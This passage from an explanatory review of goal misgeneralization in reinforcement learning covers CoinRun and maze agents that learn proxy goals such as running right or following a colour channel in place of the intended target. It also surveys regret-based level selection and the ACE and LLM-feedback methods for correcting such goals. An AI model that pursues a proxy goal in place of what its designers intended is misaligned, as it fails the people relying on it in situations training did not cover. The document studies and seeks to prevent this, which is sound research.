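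*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point: if a training environment fits more than one goal, the agent may learn the wrong one. In its example, an agent is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or which label a human engineer would give it. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code that would fool the engineer. A proxy goal does not have to fit the training environment perfectly to be learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that following the proxy still earns close to the best average reward if levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough.

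Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The 2021 version, by Koch and colleagues, draws on Hubinger and colleagues to list factors that make an agent more likely to learn a particular proxy:

- The proxy is simpler than the intended goal.
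- The intended goal rarely yields any reward, but the agent can make progress on the proxy often.
- The reward is hard to predict without using the proxy, and the proxy itself is easy to predict. When the reward is hard to predict, a larger network may reduce the risk, because it can model the reward better.

Like Barnett, they point to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who want friendship, food and love. Many such proxies occur more often or are easier to predict than reproduction.

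The Procgen experiments don't test this list well. Koch and colleagues suggest that the CoinRun and maze agents learned their proxies because the proxies require simple actions, such as moving as far right as possible. But they also note that a simple visual feature, the yellow coin or the cheese, could have identified the true goal. Which goal is simpler depends on whether one compares the actions or the images, and the team measured neither. adamShimi, commenting on the forum post that announced the experiments, added that finding the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right.

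CoinRun also does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency, because both favour moving right as the proxy. The character can move further right at almost every step but reaches the coin only once per level.

### What the actor and the critic learned

The goals of moving right and reaching the end wall also fit CoinRun's training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested which of the two their agent had learned, and the results differed between the critic and the actor.

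They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the end of the level. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the coin as well as the wall, so the coin may have a small influence in some images.

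To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that the character could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked around timestep 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin lay in training. If the actor had sought the situations with the highest value estimates, the character would have stayed there or come back. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since moving right stands in for the wall and the wall stands in for the coin.

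The test clearly shows that the outputs of the actor and the critic had diverged. It is weaker evidence that the actor was pursuing "right" as a goal, because training episodes ended when the character took the coin beside the wall. The actor therefore never had a reason to learn to stop there and had no experience of what lay beyond. The result still matters for inferring an agent's goal from its value function. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

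Later work suggests why the actor and critic might diverge. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor and the critic separate networks and measured what information each extracted from the image. In PPO agents trained on Procgen, the critic's features carried 35% more information about the identity of the training level than shared features did, and the actor's carried 20% less. The critic's features also made it much easier to tell whether two moments were consecutive, while the actor's made it harder.

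Garcin and colleagues argue that one set of features generally can't be ideal for both the actor and the critic. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs to know only whether to accept or reject the current part, whereas the critic must estimate the reward from all the parts still to come. The connection to CoinRun is only suggestive, because Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of their layers, and Garcin and colleagues did not study which goals agents learn.

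### What became of the coin detector

It is surprising at first that a critic would ignore the coin, because Hilton and colleagues had found a direction in their CoinRun network that detects coins and usually raises the value estimate. But when jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved, the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. They then extracted a new set of directions from the altered levels. Several responded to coins in combination with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. In one full episode, the value estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more as the character approached the end wall.

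Jacob Hilton replied in a comment under the post. He agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised several points about how the team had analysed the network:

- The network had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the painted velocity squares. The images were therefore less familiar to the network than the team had realized.
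- The team used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to calculate attribution. The coin direction might still affect the value estimate, but too weakly for the method to select it.
- If its effect really had shrunk, the early layers might respond less to a moved coin, or the later layers might give that response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
- The new directions might depend on coins less than they appeared to. Coins can be present in most of the images that activate a direction most strongly, even if it gives them little weight. Hilton saw a similar problem in the earlier "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction.

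He proposed choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then calculating attribution on the altered ones, which would show whether the coin direction was still active but unused. His explanations remain untested.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the test with 950 images used a different network from Hilton and colleagues'. Separately trained networks may differ in how much they rely on the coin and on the end wall to predict success.

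### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the target at random so that the agent couldn't use position as a proxy. They trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it seemed to have learned the target's colour rather than its shape. Koch and colleagues had earlier described a similar test in which an agent trained on a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem.

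The training reward fits "reach the line" and "reach the yellow object" equally well, so neither choice is wrong. The question is whether the agent's choice shows a general bias towards colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When the objects were visible, they took up one to four pixels, which leaves little shape to recognize. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it was the only object it could see.

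They therefore built a simpler maze, always 5 by 5 cells with no dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement, so a long average episode was a sign of a capability failure.

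The first agent again chose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of the agents had a strong preference for the gem and usually reached it first, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer navigate.

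### Three colour channels

The explanation is that the network receives the image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together. The table shows which grids each object is visible in when the maze has a plain black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
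| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward is the same in each case. If it relies on the green channel, it cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Its apparent preference for yellow over lines may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

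Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, less than the researchers had expected.

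Shape may account for some of the rest. An agent that relies on the red channel sees both the red line and the yellow gem at full brightness, so the channel alone can't determine its choice. Another result is also hard to explain by color channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralization. But the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

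Rare behaviour appeared only in large samples of agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. A researcher who trained ten agents would probably have missed both.

### Goals learned in sequence

Brown and Young studied how the whole course of training shapes an agent's goals. Their agents move through 8 by 8 mazes in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The target has a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent gains 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.1 for every other step.

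Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible targets for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on a second target for another 3 million steps, which gave 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that sometimes contained a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward. To measure preferences, they ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach, and recorded which object it reached first.

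Shape usually had more influence than colour, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result, but the strength of each feature varied. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The experiments used different networks and drew the objects differently and at different sizes, so neither result supports a general rule about colour and shape.

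Earlier goals also persisted, so the order of training targets could change an agent's final preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned a reward in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it and limited learning about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Heading for red objects already earned the reward, so the agent had little need to learn about the new shape.

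### A model that predicts preferences

Brown and Young turned these patterns into a predictive model, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the network with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. An object's value is

v(φ) = φ · Sw

Here φ lists which of ten colours and shapes the object has, and S is a table of fitted numbers that describes how strongly features influence learning and each other. A higher value means a higher predicted chance that the agent will go to the object. Simulated training on a target raises its value towards a fixed level, 1/τ, where τ is another fitted number. If w starts at zero, the value of any other object φ′ after training on φ is then

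v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The fraction measures how similar the two objects are for learning. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% and a red ring 47%. The model therefore reproduces the difference between the agent trained on the cross, which follows shape, and the agent trained on the diamond, which follows colour. The simulation starts a second stage of training from the numbers the first stage produced, which is how earlier goals persist.

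The model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, leaving out near-ties. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.0%. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7% on these two measures, so an agent's earlier training also matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 87.1% and 78.6%, which suggests that order has only a small effect overall.

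These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model's average error was almost the same for held-out agents. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted two-stage agents well, with about half the error of guessing that every outcome was equally likely.

### Predicting the proxy in advance

Such a model needs a list of the relevant features and many agents trained in the same kind of maze. It would not have helped Langosco and colleagues predict that a CoinRun agent would run right, because direction is not among its features. They propose future work on which proxies agents are most likely to learn. Designers can list the features that always accompany the reward in training, but the experiments so far give them no reliable way to rank those features in a new environment.

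Findings about one agent also vary in how well they apply to another. In CoinRun, the bias towards running right is strong enough to recur across random seeds, and separately trained agents in Shah and colleagues' experiments and in the 2023 paper *CoinRun* also ran past the coin. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, by contrast, the red and green channels work almost equally well, and the random seed can determine which one an agent learns to use. Testing a single agent there therefore reveals little about what the same training would produce again. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one seed, so some of the preferences their model failed to predict may have been due to chance.

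## Choosing training levels by regret

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but designers can do this only if they know which feature to vary. An algorithm can instead search for levels in which the current agent earns much less than it could. If the agent runs past the coin whenever the coin has moved, the levels it finds will include ones with a moved coin. Training on more of these levels then rewards the agent for going to the coin.

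This approach is a form of unsupervised environment design, in which designers leave some features of the levels open and an algorithm sets them to suit the agent's current abilities. Researchers developed it to help agents learn faster and cope with harder levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested whether it also prevents goal misgeneralization.

### Replaying levels the agent can learn from

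Procgen agents normally train on levels drawn at random, however well they already play them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead scores each level based on the errors in the value function's predictions. The value function correctly predicts success in levels the agent has mastered and failure in levels far beyond its abilities, so the errors tend to be largest in levels the agent solves only some of the time. Jiang and colleagues expected the agent to learn most from those levels.

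After an episode of T steps, the level's score is

S = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k |

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

The prediction error at step k, δ_k, is the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next situation, minus the estimate for the current one. The inner sum adds the errors from step t onwards, using the discount γ and a second factor, λ, to give later errors less weight. The vertical bars remove the sign, so large errors in either direction give a level a high score.

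Training then repeats these steps:

1. Decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. With a fixed training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels already played.
2. Draw a new level at random, or choose an old one by its score. Some of the time, favour levels that the agent has not played for a long while, because their scores are out of date.
3. Play an episode in the chosen level.
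4. Recalculate the level's score and note when the agent played it.
5. After enough episodes, update the policy with PPO.

On Procgen, 90% of the replay probability depended on the ranking by score, with weights proportional to 1/rank¹⁰, so the highest-scoring level got about 90% of replays until its score dropped.

Jiang and colleagues ran the standard easy test on all sixteen Procgen games, and replay significantly improved scores on unseen levels in ten of them. Replay alone averaged 128% of the score with random sampling, and adding the altered images of UCB-DrAC raised this to 176%. Replay alone made little difference in the three games that safety researchers use most. CoinRun scores rose from 8.6 to 8.8 and Heist scores from 2.8 to 2.9, while Maze scores stayed at 5.5. Replay also could not have corrected an agent's goal in the standard CoinRun, which has no distinguishing levels.

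### PAIRED and the definition of regret

A large prediction error does not mean that the agent could have done better. Regret measures that directly. For a policy π in a level θ, it is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V(π; θ) is the average discounted reward that policy π earns in level θ, and the maximum is over all possible policies. If the best policy would earn 0.9 in a maze and the agent earns 0.2, its regret is 0.7. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the regret is 0.

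*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the field of unsupervised environment design its name and used regret to avoid impossible levels. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's score can succeed by building a maze with no way through, whereas one rewarded for regret gets nothing for such a maze, because no agent could solve it.

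Their method, PAIRED, has to estimate regret because the best possible score in a new level is unknown. It trains three networks together:

- The adversary builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
- The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to train.
- The antagonist plays the same mazes, and its best score serves as an estimate of the best possible score.

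The adversary and the antagonist both receive the same reward, which is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary therefore gains most from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Faster solutions score higher, so the adversary does best with the easiest of these mazes. As the protagonist learns to solve them, the adversary has to build harder ones.

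Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither the protagonist nor the other two networks acting together could do better by changing strategy. A minimax regret policy makes the agent's largest regret in any level as small as possible.

In two difficult hand-designed mazes, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a score-minimizing adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never did.

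The adversary is hard to train, however, because it learns how useful a maze was only after placing the last obstacle. It can also exploit differences between the two agents. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues applied PAIRED to a car-racing game, where the adversary came to favour simple tracks that suited the antagonist. The protagonist drove poorly even on simple tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED about as good as replay-based methods, partly by rewarding all three networks for less predictable behaviour.

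### Robust replay and ACCEL

The 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues shows that replay can find high-regret levels without training an adversary network. A random generator supplies levels, and the replay algorithm keeps those with the most regret. Unlike the original algorithm, this version, called robust replay, scores levels by estimated regret, for example by comparing the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level with the value function's current predictions. It also trains the agent only on replayed levels, and the agent plays new levels only so that they can be scored.

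Discarding the experience from new levels seems wasteful, but training on random levels can pull the agent away from a minimax regret policy. Suppose a share p of training uses levels chosen to maximize regret and the rest uses random ones. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. With p = 1, it is 0.

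Robust replay also worked better in practice. On 20 racing tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, it significantly outperformed the original version while using half as many training updates. In mazes, both versions needed well under 250 million steps to do better than PAIRED did after 3 billion. The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues do not prove that it will. Replay is also limited to levels that the generator produces, so it may take a long time to find a rare but important kind.

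*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) addressed this limitation with a method called ACCEL. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing walls. The agent plays the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL keeps the level if the estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If they do, ACCEL can turn one useful level into many, whereas a random generator has to find each one separately.

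In the maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms and made them more complex through edits. Its agents solved 53% of mazes measuring 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, while agents trained with robust replay solved 25%. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

### Two theorems about the wrong goal

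Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best possible reward for the intended goal. They recognized that an agent with the wrong goal has high regret in such levels. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns the best possible reward for the intended goal.

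The theorems assume that a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels met after training are C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. Total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1. Since training rarely finds the best policy, both theorems allow the trained policy to fall short of the optimum by up to ε. V(π; Λ) is the average reward of policy π over a mix of levels Λ.

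The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and satisfies

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

Here Λ_deploy is the mix of levels the policy meets after training. The policy performs well enough to be accepted in training, but afterwards it falls short by more than βC. It is accepted because it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

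The second theorem is about training to minimize the worst-case regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, then

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

This holds for any proxy goal and any mix of levels from the same set. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of them.

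Suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and C = 0.8. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the allowed 0.02, so ordinary training can produce it. After training, this agent can fall more than 0.8 short of the best possible reward if every level is distinguishing (β = 1), or more than 0.4 short if half of them are. Minimax regret training with the same ε rules this agent out, because its regret in some levels is above 0.8. Any agent that minimax regret training allows falls at most 0.02 short.

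Ordinary training would also rule out the proxy-seeking agent if distinguishing levels were common enough. If they make up a fraction α of levels and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss is more than 0.8α. That loss exceeds 0.02 when α is at least 0.025.

The first theorem shows that ordinary training can produce a proxy-seeking agent, not that it will. The comparison also favours minimax regret by using the same ε for both objectives, because coming within 0.02 of the best reward in every level is much harder than doing so on average.

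The second guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. Suppose two levels look the same at first, but the reward is to the left in one and to the right in the other. No policy can perform perfectly in both, so some regret is unavoidable. A policy can then satisfy minimax regret without reducing its regret in other levels below that amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound to account for this.

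### Three gridworlds

To test these predictions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simple maze games modelled on the modified Procgen games. They wrote the games in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, which made it easier to control how the levels were generated. Each maze is 13 by 13 squares, and the agent sees the whole maze as grids of zeros and ones instead of a colour image. They used the same training algorithm as in the Procgen experiments and a similar network.

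Each game has a generator for ordinary levels and another for levels that are mostly distinguishing. The team varied the share of training levels from the second generator between 0.00001 and 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. They then tested the agents only on levels from the second generator. The last column of the table shows roughly what share ordinary training, which draws levels at random, needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

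| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

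The team compared ordinary training with robust replay and ACCEL, using two estimates of regret. One subtracts the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. The other subtracts that average from the level's exact maximum reward, which a separate program calculates. ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so they could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

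In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three games even with 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. The regret-based methods worked by choosing distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them. None could do this if the generator never produced any, but ACCEL succeeded even then when the team allowed its edits to move the cheese.

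The team tested one agent from each setting on 122 versions of the same maze, with the cheese in a different square each time. Some agents trained with regret-based methods still failed when the cheese was in certain squares.

These methods also took about twice as long to run, because the agent plays many levels only to score them. In Cheese on a Dish, extending ordinary training from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps gradually corrected the agent's goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, the longer training still did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps.

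Choosing levels by regret rather than low reward also mattered. When the team changed the replay methods to favour levels with the lowest reward, about 80% of the stored levels in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable in most runs. Agents trained this way performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

### How this compares with 2% in CoinRun

In CoinRun, misgeneralization fell greatly when 2% of the training levels were distinguishing levels. Ordinary training needed about five times that share in two of the gridworlds. The CoinRun threshold may be even lower than 2%, because the experiment did not test any smaller positive share. The games, images and networks' inputs differ, so a direct comparison is difficult, but 2% is clearly not a safe rule for other games.

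The threshold can change within one game. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six input grids to show the dish and only one to show the cheese, in order to bias the agent towards the dish. With one grid for each, ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels were distinguishing. Adding more dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This makes the regret-based methods more practical, because designers may not know how strongly a network favours a particular proxy.

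### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own past scores. An agent rarely earns a high reward by chance in a distinguishing level, because there are only three chests. If the best possible reward is 2.5, the agent usually earns 1.5, and its highest score so far is 1.6, then the true regret is 1.0 but the estimated regret is only 0.1. ACCEL is then unlikely to keep the level.

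Inaccurate estimates harmed ACCEL even more than they harmed robust replay, apparently because ACCEL is more flexible: it edits levels, so it can fill its store with variations on the wrong ones. ACCEL succeeded when given the exact maximum, which suggests the estimate was the problem. But calculating that maximum meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level, which is practical only in a small game.

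This is a particular difficulty for correcting an agent's goal, because an agent that consistently pursues the proxy may never earn the higher reward that would reveal its mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best possible reward, as PAIRED does, or using the value function's predictions. They expect these methods to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare levels with high regret. The Keys and Chests result suggests that a more powerful search helps only if the regret estimates are sound.

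### What the method takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels, but not that designers can recognize those levels or know the proxy goal. In CoinRun, someone would still have to change the generator, or allow edits, so that the coin could move. The designer would not need to know that the coin's position was the feature that mattered, or decide how often to vary it.

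They also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure when the reward is for reaching a piece of cheese. In more complicated tasks, designers may specify the reward with ordinary situations in mind, and it may be wrong in the rare ones that the adversary finds. Training would then reinforce the wrong behaviour in those situations.

### Later work on regret

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, and a level generator that receives more frequent feedback while it builds a level. Together, these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. Future work could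 test whether the new estimate prevents the failure in Keys and Chests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses prioritized level replay, choosing among stored levels with the same combination of scores and time since last play.

Regret may not measure what matters most for safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing an agent with the best possible policy cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. An agent can have high regret and still leave people better off than if they had not used it. Marklund et al. therefore compare the agent's performance with the value of what would happen without an agent and the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second value is typically far lower, and the closer an agent's performance falls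 to it, the more catastrophic that performance is.

In the cheese games, high regret means only that the mouse missed some cheese. In a task where an agent could also cause damage, a missed opportunity and a harmful action could have the same regret, so a regret-based method would give them the same priority in training.

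## Correcting the goal with unlabelled levels, expert help or language

Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in a few levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by regret. Both methods need training levels in which the coin has moved and the agent still gets the correct reward. Outside games, designers may be able to record unfamiliar situations but not score them. Researchers have therefore tried to correct the agent's goal with other information, such as levels without rewards, expert advice, or a description of the task in words.

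### Two candidate rewards

Stuart Armstrong and four colleagues describe the first approach in their 2023 paper *CoinRun*. Their method is called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Images of levels with a moved coin reveal that getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end can come apart, even if nobody says which one earns the reward. ACE works as follows:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and records which situations brought a reward. Each record contains the last two images, which together show how the character is moving, and a bar whose shade of grey encodes the action.
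2. The agent explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 timesteps. It gets no reward information there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one paid for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.
4. A person sees two images, one that scores highly under each candidate, and picks the one that shows success.
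5. The agent trains for another 100,000 timesteps on levels with moved coins, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version maximizes the average of the two candidates instead of having a human choose between them. The table shows how often each agent got the moved coin.

| Agent | Levels with coin collected (%) | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores the coin | 55.50 | 0 |
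| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70 | 16.20 |

The standard agent and the ACE agent each played 50,000 levels, so luck in the choice of levels accounts for only a few tenths of a percentage point. The paper gives no results for repeated training runs, which could vary more.

Armstrong and colleagues call the result a more than fourfold improvement (16.20 against 3.63). ACE collected the coin at a rate 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent, but still missed it in 28% of levels. It is hard to tell how many of those failures come from the wrong goal rather than difficult terrain without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels.

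The agents' behaviour is the clearest sign of a changed goal. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin beside them and ended the level before the monsters could reach it.

### Two baselines for ignoring the coin

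The baseline in the table is a program that chooses at random among moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. For their baseline, Langosco and colleagues had instead estimated how well an agent would do if the coin were invisible.

The two teams also counted different outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues counted levels in which the agent got the coin, while Langosco and colleagues counted those in which it missed the coin and reached the end. An agent that dies before reaching either fails by the first measure but does not count as misgeneralizing by the second, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. According to a footnote in *CoinRun*, one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the baselines differ and considered the new scoring method reasonable.

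The random program is a weak control because it never learns to avoid obstacles. A skilled agent that could not see coins would survive longer and so hit more coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues accept that this could explain the standard agent's entire 3.63-point lead over the random program. If it does, the standard agent is the better baseline, and ACE's gain over it is 12.57 points. The fourfold ratio would then be meaningless, because it divides by a lead that doesn't measure coin-seeking.

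### How two classifiers learn to disagree

The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary, does not explain how the algorithm finds its two candidates, and does not link to any code. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked at Aligned AI Limited, the company behind ACE, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patent pending" version for image and text classifiers. The method trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples but differ on some unlabelled ones.

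Applied to CoinRun, two classifiers might learn to tell whether an image shows success. Both have to give the right answer in ordinary levels, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. ACE then finds the unlabelled images on which the two are already most likely to disagree, and trains them to disagree there with more confidence. For images where the first classifier leans towards 0 and the second towards 1, the training loss is

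L = (1/k) Σ_i [ −log p₁(0 | x_i) − log p₂(1 | x_i) ]

Here p₁(0 | x_i) is the probability the first classifier assigns to answer 0 for image x_i, and p₂(1 | x_i) is the probability the second assigns to answer 1. The sum covers only the k images with the highest product of these probabilities. A matching loss covers the opposite disagreement, where the first classifier favours 1 and the second favours 0. If one classifier initially relies slightly more on the end wall and the other on the coin, an image of a coin far from the wall can enter the sum, and training then widens the difference.

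The value of k depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the concepts disagree. The designer has to assume a minimum mix rate. With 1,000 images and an assumed minimum of 10%, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, k is 50. ACE does not train the classifiers to disagree on the remaining images.

Earlier methods make stronger assumptions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, introduced DivDis, which trains classifiers whose answers on unlabelled data are statistically independent of each other. The paper tested it on data such as bird photographs in which every waterbird appeared against water. According to Daniels and colleagues, DivDis works best when the two concepts, such as bird type and background, disagree about half the time, and another method, D-BAT, when they always disagree.

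Daniels and colleagues varied the true mix rate, which is how often the goals conflict, in six datasets. When the true rate was 10%, ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% beat all the other methods, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With an assumed minimum of 50%, ACE was best at true rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. Designers therefore need a rough idea of the true rate, which Daniels and colleagues propose inferring from the loss on held-out data.

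ACE could also fail in CoinRun if neither candidate goal is the intended one, because the game has at least three goals to tell apart: the coin, the wall and the direction. A person shown one image for the wall and another for the direction would have no correct answer to choose.

### A language model as the judge

ACE uses a single human judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) obtained thousands of judgements from the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They used the maze experiment in which Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the top-right region where the cheese is placed during training.

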